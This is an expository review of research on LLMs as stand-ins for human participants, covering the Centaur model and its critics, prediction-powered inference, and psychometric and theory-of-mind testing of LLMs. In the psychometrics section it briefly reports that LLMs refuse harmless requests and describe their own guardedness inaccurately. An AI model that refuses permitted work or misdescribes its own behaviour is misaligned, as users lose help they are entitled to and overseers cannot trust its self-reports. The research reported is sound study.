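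Zhicheng Lin replied to the wider idea of replacing participants in *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*. In his view, researchers go wrong when they

- equate predicting tokens with human intelligence;
- treat an LLM as the average human;
- take a match with human data as an explanation of it;
- attribute human qualities to AI systems;
- treat social identities as fixed essences;
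- substitute an LLM's output for human evidence.

Lin argues for the first point at length in an earlier version, *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (2024). An LLM completing the sentence "Mao Zedong was..." returns a likely continuation, not an opinion of Mao. The continuation depends on its training data and on whether developers have trained it to be neutral. Lin adds that an LLM's words have no connection to experience of the world, and that building a system that behaves like a human in all circumstances is computationally intractable.

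These are good reasons not to call an LLM a mind, but an LLM could predict human answers accurately without being one. A researcher only needs it to predict the answers in a particular study, not to behave like a human in all circumstances. The second and fifth fallacies are stronger objections to substituting LLMs for participants because they concern accuracy. Developers train LLMs to know more than the average person, which is why a sample of simulated participants can agree on the melting point of aluminium. The third fallacy, which is the mistake Guest and Martin describe, matters only to researchers who want to explain human behaviour as well as predict it.

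Lin accepts LLMs as tools for role-play and for quickly testing hypotheses, as long as researchers check the output against human data. In practice, this is close to Dillion's first two uses.

The remaining disagreement is about what could justify trusting an LLM without such a check. Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, connects it to a debate about computer simulations in general. Reliabilists think a record of success can justify trusting a simulation that nobody fully understands. Their opponents also want evidence that the simulation reaches its results in the right way, since a flawed procedure can give correct answers for a time. The regressions in *Snake Oil or Panacea?* had a good record until the conditions changed, which supports the opponents. But a reliabilist can reply that the record was too narrow, and that an LLM that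 succeeded across many kinds of conditions and populations would deserve more trust.

Molly Crockett and Lisa Messeri make a different objection in *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science*. They think simulated participants may make psychology narrower, though enthusiasts hope they will let psychologists study many more groups of people. Researchers would keep using the tasks and viewpoints that suit LLMs, while believing that their findings apply more widely than they do.

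In *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, Crockett (2026) recommends open-source LLMs because companies such as OpenAI keep altering their LLMs and don't disclose what data they trained them on.

A published reply, *AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, calls the critique correct but incomplete. It distinguishes using LLMs to replace participants from using them to make research on diverse people easier. Studies across cultures are expensive, some communities have reason to distrust recruiters, and researchers cannot survey people who have died. The reply argues that LLMs can lower these barriers if researchers combine them with human validation.

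The distinction is useful, and drawing it means accepting Crockett and Messeri's point about replacement. But validation is hardest for people researchers can't reach. Checking how accurately an LLM represents medieval farmers would require answers from medieval farmers, which is the extrapolator's circle again.

### Correcting simulated answers with human ones

When researchers can reach some of the people, they can measure how far off the LLM is and correct for it. Suppose they want to know what share of a population supports a policy. The LLM simulates 10,000 people with realistic personas, and 62% say yes. The researchers also put the question to a random sample of real people and have the LLM simulate each of them. In this paired sample, 60% of the simulated answers are yes, but only 48% of the real ones. The estimate is

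mean of simulated answers − mean (simulated − human) in the paired sample

= 0.62 − (0.60 − 0.48) = 0.50.

Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. It adjusts the human figure of 48% because the LLM gave 62% for the whole population but 60% for the people in the paired sample, which suggests that the sample happened to include slightly too few supporters. Adding back those two points gives an estimate of 50%.

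The estimate is right on average however bad the LLM is, provided that the real people are a random sample of the population that the personas describe. A bad LLM makes the estimate less precise instead. If N is the number of simulated people, n the number of real ones, and the two groups are separate samples, then

variance of the estimate = Var(simulated) / N + Var(simulated − human) / n.

The first term is tiny when N is large. The human answers alone would give a variance of Var(human) / n, so the method saves human data only if the differences between simulated and real answers vary less than the real answers themselves. If simulated and human answers have the same variance, this requires a correlation ρ above 0.5 between a person's real answer and the simulated one. The middle column below shows how many people a study without an LLM would need to match the precision of a study with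 100 people and an LLM.

| Correlation ρ | Simple correction | Correction with the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 167 | 196 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 133 |
| 0.3 | 71 | 110 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the simple correction is worse than ignoring the LLM. Researchers can avoid this by giving the simulated answers less weight when they predict people poorly. With the best weight, the variance is (1 − ρ²) times what the human answers alone would give, so the LLM does no harm but may also do little good. (The researchers have to estimate the weight from the data, which costs some precision in a small sample.)

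This method depends on how well LLM answers correlate with human answers across individuals, but most of the successes in the large replications concern averages. An LLM whose simulated participants all gave the same answer would contribute nothing, even if that answer was close to the human mean, because the correction would cancel it exactly. The lack of variation in silicon samples and the poor results of digital twins therefore limit how much human data this method can save. Training LLMs on people's past responses, as Kolluri, Wu and colleagues did in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, might raise the correlation.

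In an experiment, researchers want to measure the difference between conditions, so they need real participants in each one. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) shows when several versions of the correction improve precision, including one that sets the weight separately for each condition. The paper's software also helps researchers decide how to split a budget between human participants and simulation.

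The 12-point error in the example applies only to one question, one population and one version of the LLM. If researchers change any of these, they have to measure the error again with new human answers because, as with the transport formula, the simulated data can't show whether it has changed. Simulated answers also improve estimates for small groups less than the total number of answers suggests. If only ten of the real participants are over 80, the correction for people over 80 is based on ten answers, however many the LLM has simulated.

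## Centaur, a language model fitted to human choices

Besides prompting an LLM to give human-like answers, researchers can train it on what people chose in past experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues did this with data from 160 experiments and named the result Centaur. It predicted people's choices better than almost all the models psychologists had built for particular tasks. The paper presents Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, but critics have disputed both how it makes its predictions and whether they explain anything about people.

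### Adding human choices to Llama

Binz and colleagues first wrote out each experiment as text. Each transcript contains the instructions, then everything one participant saw and did. In one experiment, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines, and the text records each key press and the points it earned. The collection, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, mostly in experiments on learning and decision-making.

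The researchers started from Llama 3.1 70B, an LLM from Meta with 70 billion weights, and left those weights unchanged. They added a small correction to each layer. Where Llama turns a layer's input X into XW, Centaur computes

XW + αXL₁L₂,

where L₁ and L₂ hold the new weights and α sets the strength of the correction. L₁ squeezes the input down to eight numbers and L₂ expands them again, which keeps the correction small. For a layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, an unrestricted correction would need 64 million weights, but this one needs 128,000. In total, the new weights amount to 0.15% of Llama's. Training went through the transcripts once and adjusted the new weights only for errors in predicting the participants' responses, not the rest of the text.

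### What the scores mean

Binz and colleagues measured accuracy by negative log-likelihood, which is surprisal with natural logarithms. The score for a person's response is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that response. Lower scores are better. If someone presses B, a model that gave B a probability of 0.8 scores 0.22, and one that gave it 0.1 scores 2.30. A model that gives each of two keys a probability of 0.5 always scores 0.69.

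Centaur was trained on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment, and the first row of the table shows its average score on the other 10%. The remaining rows cover experiments that were not in its training data.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| New structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
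| New domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A score of 0.44 means that the model typically assigned a probability of 64% to the response the person made, and a score of 0.56 means 57%. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment, so its advantage is consistent, though not enormous.

The comparison also favoured Centaur because each cognitive model used a single set of parameters for all participants. Psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Centaur can adapt to each participant because it reads that person's earlier choices before predicting the next one.

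The new experiments differed from the training data to varying degrees. For the new cover story, Binz and colleagues used a task in which people make a first choice, which usually leads to a particular place, and then a second choice there, which may bring a reward. Centaur was trained on a version with spaceships and tested on one with magic carpets. The task with a new structure offered three options, whereas similar tasks in Psych-101 had either two or more than three. The cognitive model did badly on this task partly because it kept parameters fitted to a two-option task. The new domain was logical reasoning, with questions based on a law school admission test. Centaur also scored better than Llama in six further experiments, and the difference was significant in five.

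Later results also support some generalisation. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a larger collection of data from 208,021 people. On its new tasks, Centaur predicted responses better than the LLM it was built from, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. The further training that turns LLMs into assistants usually made their predictions of human responses worse.

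### Brain activity and response times

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur's internal activity to predict fMRI recordings from 94 people doing the two-stage task. Centaur did better than Llama at every layer they tested, although its training included no brain data. But its predictions were most accurate in the left motor cortex, and the participants were pressing keys with their right hands. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Centaur's success there may come from predicting which key people would press. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) ask whether this explains the whole improvement. When people only read sentences in the scanner, training on choices raised the correlation by just 0.007.

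A similar doubt applies to response times. People respond more slowly when they are less certain what to choose, and the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions tracked response times better than Llama's or the cognitive models' did. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) objects that this uncertainty is calculated entirely from the predicted choice probabilities. A model that predicts choices better should therefore also predict response times better, even if the way it makes its predictions has nothing in common with how people choose.

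### Predicting choices without the task

Centaur can exploit patterns in a person's responses that have little to do with the task. Suppose someone repeats their previous key press 80% of the time. A model that knows only this scores

−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50,

well below the 0.69 for guessing. It needs no information about slot machines or rewards.

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) tested how much Centaur depends on patterns in the sequence of choices by separating the task information from the choice history. Centaur beat the cognitive models even when the text described no psychological task. In other tasks, it underperformed when Xie and Zhu removed the choice history. They concluded that much of Centaur's advantage comes from the way each choice depends on earlier ones.

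Binz and colleagues' own paper contains evidence for this. In two experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between money now and money later, Centaur scored well above the estimated noise ceiling, which was possible because the estimate left out connections between one choice and the next. When the researchers presented every choice separately, Centaur only matched the specialised models, and both scored about half the ceiling. Matching them with a single system is still an achievement, but a much smaller one than beating them.

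Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and altered the transcripts in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J.
- They removed everything except the participant's key presses.

Without instructions, or with the misleading order, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks. With only the key presses, it beat them on two. But in every task, Centaur predicted choices significantly better from the original transcripts than from any of the altered ones, so it was using some of the information that Liu and Ding had removed.

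Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. Centaur's result when given only the key presses is good evidence that such cues can be enough to beat a cognitive model. The other two conditions are harder to interpret. In the gardening task, for example, each trial still described a tree, the participant's decision and the points it earned, so a reader could work out most of the task. The order to output J is also a poor test of a system trained to predict people. The transcript showed a participant who did not always press J, so a good predictor should have ignored the order. To find out whether Centaur uses instructions as people do, researchers could change an instruction in a way that alters people's choices and check whether Centaur's choices change in the same way.

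### Predicting one choice and producing a whole session

A model that relies on a participant's past choices may fail when it has to make its own. Namazova and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which one of two slot machines pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds switch halfway through. A model that repeats the participant's last choice predicts an adaptive participant fairly well, because it is wrong mainly when that person changes machines. When it plays by itself, it mostly stays with the first machine it picks, even after the odds switch.

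When Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur this way, feeding its own choices back into the text, it adapted only weakly to the switch, and in some runs not at all. Llama adapted more, though it predicted individual choices less accurately. The comparison data for this task came from a standard learning model, not from people. On the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which requires discovering a sorting rule and noticing when it changes, Centaur made many more errors than people.

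The evidence conflicts on a third task, in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues reported that in simulated sessions Centaur earned about as much as people, 54.1 points against 52.8, and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not reproduce the increase in exploration when more choices were left. A model can earn similar average rewards to people without showing the effect that the experiment was designed to measure, so researchers who want to use Centaur as a simulated participant should check for that effect directly.

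Binz has defended the paper by pointing to another of its simulations. People who watch others play simple games can learn to predict human players, but are worse at predicting artificial players whose moves have matching statistics. Centaur showed the same difference, predicting human players with 64% accuracy and artificial ones with 35%. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur must therefore have picked up something important about human cognition. That is plausible, but Centaur may only have learned what human strategies usually look like.

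### Does prediction explain anything?

Jeffrey Bowers, who had led the earlier criticism of networks as models of vision, responded with colleagues in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025). They argue that nobody has tested Centaur severely enough to know whether it reproduces many of the effects that matter to psychological theory. They also object that it lacks the most basic limits of human thought. Science (2025) reported that in their tests Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, while people usually recall about seven, and could be prompted to respond in one millisecond. Psych-101 includes a digit-memory test, but learning from people's answers evidently did not give Centaur a human memory limit.

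Their third objection would apply even if Centaur passed all these tests. Like McCloskey on the reading network, they argue that successful prediction is not yet an explanation. Orr and colleagues develop this point by asking what psychologists would conclude if Centaur predicted poorly. The fault could lie in the data, the training method, the transformer design or any of the 70 billion weights, and none of these corresponds to a claim about cognition. Established theories of the whole mind, such as the computer programs Soar and ACT-R, rule out some behaviour, such as memories becoming easier to recall simply because time has passed. Centaur could presumably learn to predict such behaviour if the transcripts contained it.

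The claim that Centaur can simulate participants is testable, and the card-sorting result counts against it, so "not even wrong" is too strong to apply to all claims about Centaur. But Orr and colleagues are right that such a failure doesn't show which idea about the mind psychologists should abandon.

In *Zenon's Demon* (2026), Orr and colleagues also deny that Centaur is general. They argue that it performs only one task, continuing a story about somebody taking part in an experiment. This conclusion follows largely from their definition of a task, which includes the procedure a system uses. By that definition, a person who used one general procedure in every experiment would also be performing a single task. The stronger part of their argument is that reading about an experiment differs from taking part in it. *Not Even Wrong* suggests testing how much this matters by giving people the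 same transcripts and asking them to predict the responses.

Da Pelo and colleagues call it an "ascription fallacy" to infer human-like mechanisms from human-like performance. Their framework, LAPITHS, scores a system on its mechanisms, its range of abilities and its match to human behaviour. On the two-stage task, Centaur scored 0.96 out of 1 for behaviour but only 0.17 for mechanisms, and 0.42 overall. It can retain information between the two choices, but it has no human-like memory limit, doesn't update its weights after each reward, and has no explicit procedure for planning through the possible outcomes. The contrast between behaviour and mechanisms is more informative than the overall score, which is partly a matter of judgment and ranged from 0.32 to 0.51 depending on how much each criterion counted.

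Da Pelo and colleagues also report that general-purpose LLMs came close to Centaur on this task without training on human choices, scoring 0.54 to 0.58 against Centaur's 0.51. This is weak evidence that Centaur's success is easy to reproduce, because the LLMs had access to a file showing what each option would pay on the current trial, which participants could not know before choosing. When the researchers withheld that information from two of the LLMs, their scores worsened to 0.669 and 0.688, close to guessing.

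### Using Centaur to find gaps in a theory

Binz and colleagues accept that Centaur is not yet a theory, but propose using it to improve theories that people can understand. When a theory mispredicts a choice, psychologists often can't tell whether the theory missed something or the person chose erratically. If Centaur predicts the same choice well, the theory probably missed a pattern. This method, called scientific regret minimisation, doesn't require Centaur to work as people do.

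The demonstration used an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing which ones each of four experts recommended. The experts were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. The original study had considered three strategies: adding up the recommendations weighted by accuracy, counting them, and "take the best", which follows the most accurate expert who recommended only one of the products.

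The researchers first gave the data to a version of DeepSeek-R1 and asked it to explain people's choices. They picked one of its several answers, which was that people count recommendations and use the best expert only to break ties. They turned this into a formula and calculated its Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is lower for models that predict more accurately and use fewer parameters. The new rule's AIC was 181.7, which was better than the three original strategies but worse than Centaur's 72.5.

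They then looked at the ten choices where Centaur's advantage over the rule was greatest. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer recommendations, but one that a more accurate expert favoured. The best expert apparently mattered even without a tie. So the researchers replaced the tie-break with an average of the two strategies:

score = σ × (take-the-best score) + (1 − σ) × (number of recommendations),

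where σ, between 0 and 1, is fitted to each person. In one of the cases they examined, experts 1 and 4 recommended product A, and experts 2, 3 and 4 recommended product B. The participant chose A.

| Strategy | Weight of each expert | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Counting | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Take the best | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.875 |
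| Average, if σ = 0.9 | 1, 0.55, 0.325, 0.2125 | 1.2125 | 1.0875 |

The revised rule had an AIC of 71.7, about the same as Centaur's, with only two parameters per person. The method succeeded here because Centaur helped the researchers find a pattern that their first rule had missed, and anyone can now check that pattern. But they tested the revised rule on the same participants whose choices had suggested it, so it still needs a test on new people.

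Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine simple strategies instead of weighing all the recommendations. The choices can't establish this, because an average of two weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. A person who gave the experts weights of 1, 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125 would make exactly the same choices as one who combined the two strategies (last row of the table). Centaur helped to find a better formula for people's choices, but it didn't show the steps people take to make them. Eye tracking might help by showing which recommendations people look at and in what order. Orr and colleagues list it among the kinds of evidence missing from the Centaur study.

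### A smaller successor

Binz's group does not seem to have published a point-by-point reply to the critics. The closest is *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, in which Binz and Schulz (2026) themselves call Centaur a black box. They built a much smaller network, CORE, from principles that psychologists already accepted. Its layers store associations in memory, let them fade, and record only the difference between the input and what memory predicted. CORE has 452,608 weights and was trained only on transcripts of experiments.

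On new participants in 62 studies, CORE's average score works out at 0.44 per choice and Centaur's at 0.65, where lower is better. The comparison is unfair to Centaur, because CORE had trained on data from other participants in all of these studies, while Centaur had trained only on the older Psych-101 dataset. An ordinary transformer with a similar layout, trained on the same data as CORE, also beat Centaur, with a score of 0.55. CORE's advantage over this transformer is better evidence for CORE's design, although the two models also divided the text into different units.

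Binz and Schulz also let CORE make its own choices, as Namazova and colleagues had done with Centaur, and CORE reproduced 50 of 67 published effects. It failed to reproduce, for example, the finding by Flesch and colleagues that people learn two sorting rules better by practising one at a time.

The design lets researchers test what a particular principle contributes. Without forgetting, CORE reproduced 42 effects, and with one layer instead of six it reproduced 22. Researchers can't run the same test on Centaur, because they don't know which of its weights, if any, produce forgetting. But the results for CORE don't establish that people depend on the same principles. Binz and Schulz also concede that CORE's "principles are interpretable, but its computations are not", since training still determines what each layer stores and how quickly it forgets.

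## Giving human psychological tests to AI systems

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on psychology experiments to learn about people. Other researchers give LLMs tests that psychologists wrote for people and treat the scores as descriptions of the LLMs. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that early LLMs such as GPT-3 often scored high on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, while more recent ones score high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism.

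An LLM will answer almost any questionnaire, and the scoring rules turn its answers into a number whether or not it has anything like a personality. A change in scores therefore doesn't by itself show that LLMs have become nicer. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), Sühr, Dorner and colleagues compare giving LLMs human tests to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died.

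### What makes scores comparable

Construct validity is how well a test measures the psychological property it is meant to measure. Sühr and colleagues use a strict definition from the psychologist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues, under which the property must exist and differences in it must cause differences in the scores. An extraversion questionnaire is valid for people if they really differ in extraversion and answer differently for that reason.

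Nobody can observe extraversion directly, so psychologists assume a measurement model, which in its simplest form is

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error.

The intercept is the answer expected from someone with an average level of the trait, where the average is set to zero. The loading is how much the answer changes when the trait rises by one unit, and the error covers everything else that affects the answer. Suppose that for people an item has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.6. An answer of 3.6 then suggests that the person is one unit above average. But if an LLM's intercept is 3.6 and its loading is zero, it will tend to answer 3.6 whatever its level of the trait, even if it doesn't have the trait.

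Scores from two groups are comparable only if the test has measurement invariance, which means that

P(answer | trait, group) = P(answer | trait).

In other words, once we know the level of the trait, knowing whether a person or an LLM is answering doesn't help us predict the answer. Psychologists usually check this in steps. First, the same items must go with the same traits in both groups. Comparing how the trait relates to other things also requires equal loadings, and comparing averages requires equal intercepts as well.

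Sühr and colleagues give the example of an item from a standard personality test, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4. With standardised scores, the square of the loading is the share of the variation that the trait explains, so open-mindedness explained 36% of the variation in people's answers and about 6% in GPT-4's.

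They also warn against taking a human-like average as evidence of a human-like personality. Many questionnaires word some items in reverse, so that agreeing lowers the score. A respondent who always picks the same option therefore scores near the middle of the scale, where most human averages also lie.

### Personality questionnaires

People who say they make the first move in social situations also tend to say they make friends wherever they go. Factor analysis finds groups of questionnaire items like these, whose answers vary together, and on a good questionnaire each group corresponds to a trait. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) looked for such groups in the answers of 365 people and in about 400 runs each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. They used one questionnaire on six ordinary traits, including honesty-humility,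 and another on dark traits such as sadistic cruelty.

On the first questionnaire, people's answers formed roughly the expected groups, but those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly did not. For both LLMs, one group consisted almost entirely of reverse-worded items, whatever trait they were supposed to measure, so the wording apparently mattered more than the content. On the second questionnaire, neither LLM's answers to different items were related closely enough for a factor analysis. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, so the researchers couldn't analyse its answers at all.

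GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty on average, but the cruelty items probably weren't measuring cruelty in the model. Runs that scored higher on cruelty also tended to score higher on honesty-humility, with a correlation of 0.40, whereas in people the correlation was −0.33. Looking only at average scores might therefore have caused undue alarm.

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues that it is unreasonable to demand that LLMs pass tests of factor structure and invariance, because human data often fail them too, especially across populations. Peereboom's human sample fit the expected structure only moderately well. This is a good reason to forgive small discrepancies, but people's answers still formed recognisable traits.

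A stronger objection is that 400 runs of one LLM may be less like 400 participants than like one person filling in the same form 400 times. Personality traits describe how people differ from one another. If the runs are like one person's repeated answers, the differences between them could be mostly noise, with no reason to resemble the structure of human personality. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis depends on treating an LLM as a population.

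Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, avoided this problem by comparing 25 LLMs with one another, using a new questionnaire with 300 items about things LLMs do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. The answers formed five consistent traits. Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the LLMs' writing for the same traits. The LLMs' descriptions of themselves correlated with these ratings at only 0.09 on average. The people's ratings correlated at 0.51 with those of other LLMs that judged the same writing, so the people weren't just guessing. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it as slightly more guarded. A questionnaire can therefore be highly consistent and ask about the right sort of behaviour without measuring how an LLM behaves.

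Narrower questions sometimes predict behaviour better. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual five personality traits didn't predict how 11 LLMs behaved in four tasks. Questions about the specific behaviour did, with an average correlation of about 0.40 on three of the tasks, close to the usual figure for people. However, the LLMs had answered the questions in the same conversation as the task. In separate conversations, the correlation for giving in to social pressure fell from 0.47 to −0.07, so the LLMs had probably been following what they had just written. For honesty about their own confidence, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, so those answers may reflect a more lasting tendency.

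### The more favourable evidence

Some researchers have reached more positive conclusions. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) tested 18 LLMs and found that personality scores were reliable and valid for some of them under particular prompts, with stronger evidence for larger LLMs and those trained to follow instructions. *AI Psychometrics* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested four older LLMs on a questionnaire about technology, based on a well-established theory that people intend to use a technology if they find it useful and easy to use. The researchers asked 248 people about Amazon's product recommendations and ran each LLM 500 times.

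For GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3, the items grouped as the theory predicts, and Llama 2 failed on only some of the measures. Perceived usefulness and ease of use also both predicted the intention to buy, in every LLM as in people. Li and colleagues concluded that LLMs' answers are generally valid. But the sizes of the effects don't match:

| Respondents | Weight of usefulness | Weight of ease of use |
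|---|---|---|
| People | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Llama 2 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Ease of use mattered most to people, but usefulness mattered most in all four LLMs, so a retailer who relied on the LLMs would focus on improving usefulness instead of ease of use.

The way the researchers obtained varied answers is also a problem. They started each run by giving the LLM a random answer to a random question, then had it answer the remaining questions with all the earlier answers still in the prompt. Answers to related items may have correlated because the LLM kept them consistent with that first answer. If so, the differences between runs came from the random first answer, not from any attitude to shopping, and the test fails Borsboom's definition of validity.

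Digital twins vary more naturally because they are based on information about real people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) compared twins' answers to a personality questionnaire with those of the people they represented. The twins' answers often grouped into the expected five traits, so they passed the first step of the invariance test more often than Peereboom's LLMs would have. None passed the second step, because the loadings always differed from people's.

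### Theory of mind

Ability tests have an advantage over personality questionnaires because their questions have right answers, though an LLM may answer correctly without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

Psychologists have tried hardest to rule that out for theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others know, believe and want. The usual test involves a false belief. For example, someone finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the test-taker has to say what she thinks is inside. Children learn to answer such questions correctly at around four to six.

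In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that a version of GPT-3.5 solved 93% of his false-belief problems, about as many as nine-year-olds. In one problem, a woman reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn she can't see into. Tomer Ullman replied with slightly altered versions of the problems. When he made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed it was chocolate. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes many similar cases in which GPT-3.5 passed the original problem and failed the altered one.

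Kosinski's 2024 published study was much stricter. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks. Each consisted of a false-belief story, three similar control stories in which the belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. An LLM had to get all eight right to solve a task. The version of GPT-3.5 that had scored 93% solved 20% of the tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds. The control stories greatly lowered GPT-3.5's score, which suggests that most of its earlier successes hadn't depended on keeping track of beliefs. That explanation is less convincing for GPT-4's successes.

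Also in 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared LLMs with 1,907 people on a wider range of tests. GPT-4 did about as well as people on tests of false beliefs and better on tests of irony and hints.

Ullman's examples are no longer a good argument against current LLMs. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) uses new alterations based on the same principles, because the published ones might be in newer LLMs' training data. Reasoning LLMs coped better with alterations and changes of wording than other LLMs did. The researchers think these LLMs have become more reliable at finding the right answer, and doubt that they have acquired a new kind of reasoning about minds. Ullman's method is still useful, because you can't tell from a score on the original problems whether an LLM would also notice a change such as making the bag transparent.

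Newer experiments ask LLMs to influence characters' beliefs as well as report them. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, told LLMs to make characters believe certain things by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. For example, to make Sally think the clock is in the kitchen when it isn't, an LLM has to move it while she is elsewhere. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of tasks and was the only one of six LLMs to do better than the human participants. However, its success depended more on the story's setting, such as a hotel or a hospital, than the humans' success did.

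In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used games in which players gain by anticipating an opponent. In one, the participant played an employee who chose whether to work or shirk, while an employer chose whether to inspect. Shirking benefits the employee only if the employer doesn't inspect. The employer was a program that took account of how the employee would react to it, so participants needed more than its past choices to predict it. Some LLMs also played a version in which they had to predict the employer's choice before making their own.

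| LLM | Average points, ordinary prompt | Average points, predicting first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | At chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested | Not tested |

GPT-5 did about as well as the 67 people who played, as did GPT-4.1 when it predicted first. In a separate game of rock-paper-scissors against increasingly sophisticated opponents, GPT-5 adjusted to each one and beat the human average.

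Sohail and colleagues attribute the benefit of predicting first to better reasoning about the opponent. That explanation fits GPT-4.1, but DeepSeek and Gemini also earned far more points even though their predictions were no better than chance. Groups that changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so these two LLMs may have earned more because they became harder to predict. Points in this game therefore don't measure theory of mind alone. The researchers recognised that scores alone could mislead, and they also fitted mathematical models of different strategies to each group's choices.

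An LLM that reasons well about beliefs may also be a poor guide to how people reason about them. A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a false-belief problem with four boxes, in which Alice leaves her violin in the blue one and her sister moves it. Only 59–71% of people's answers favoured the blue box, because knowing where the violin is affects people's judgment. GPT-5 predicted 80–85%. In roughly half of its reasoning traces, it mentioned published findings of 80–90%, mostly from simpler experiments with two boxes.

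### Tests that hide an ability

One of Strachan's tests underestimated GPT-4 and overestimated Llama 2. It used stories about social blunders, such as someone calling a friend's curtains horrible without knowing that the friend has just bought them. When the researchers asked whether the speaker knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 often replied that the story didn't say. But when they asked whether the speaker was more likely to have known or not, it answered correctly. GPT-4 had made the inference but was too cautious to commit to it. Llama 2 had beaten people on the original test only because it tended to say that speakers didn't know, even in stories that suggested they did.

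Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what a system is capable of, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Performance can overstate competence, as when a student cheats, or understate it, as when a student panics in an exam. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that researchers often ignore this distinction when they compare people and machines. Networks confidently label some meaningless patterns as objects, and people seem not to, but the networks had to choose from a list of labels while people could say they saw nothing. When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone gave people labels to choose from, the participants picked the network's answer more often than chance would predict.

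Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that researchers question an LLM's successes more readily than its failures. They call the slowness to question failures "auxiliary oversight", because it overlooks test demands unrelated to the ability being tested.

To test an LLM's grammar, researchers can ask it which sentence is better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", and have it reply 1 or 2. Or they can directly compare the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences, as BLiMP does. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that LLMs usually did better on the direct test, which doesn't require them to understand a question about grammar. They found similar gaps in other tasks, and the gaps were largest for small LLMs and those with little training. A test with such added demands can therefore exaggerate the difference in knowledge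 between a small LLM and a large one.

Unequal preparation can distort comparisons between people and LLMs. In one study, people beat LLMs at judging verbs in sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received training and feedback and the LLMs had not. When Andrew Lampinen gave LLMs a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

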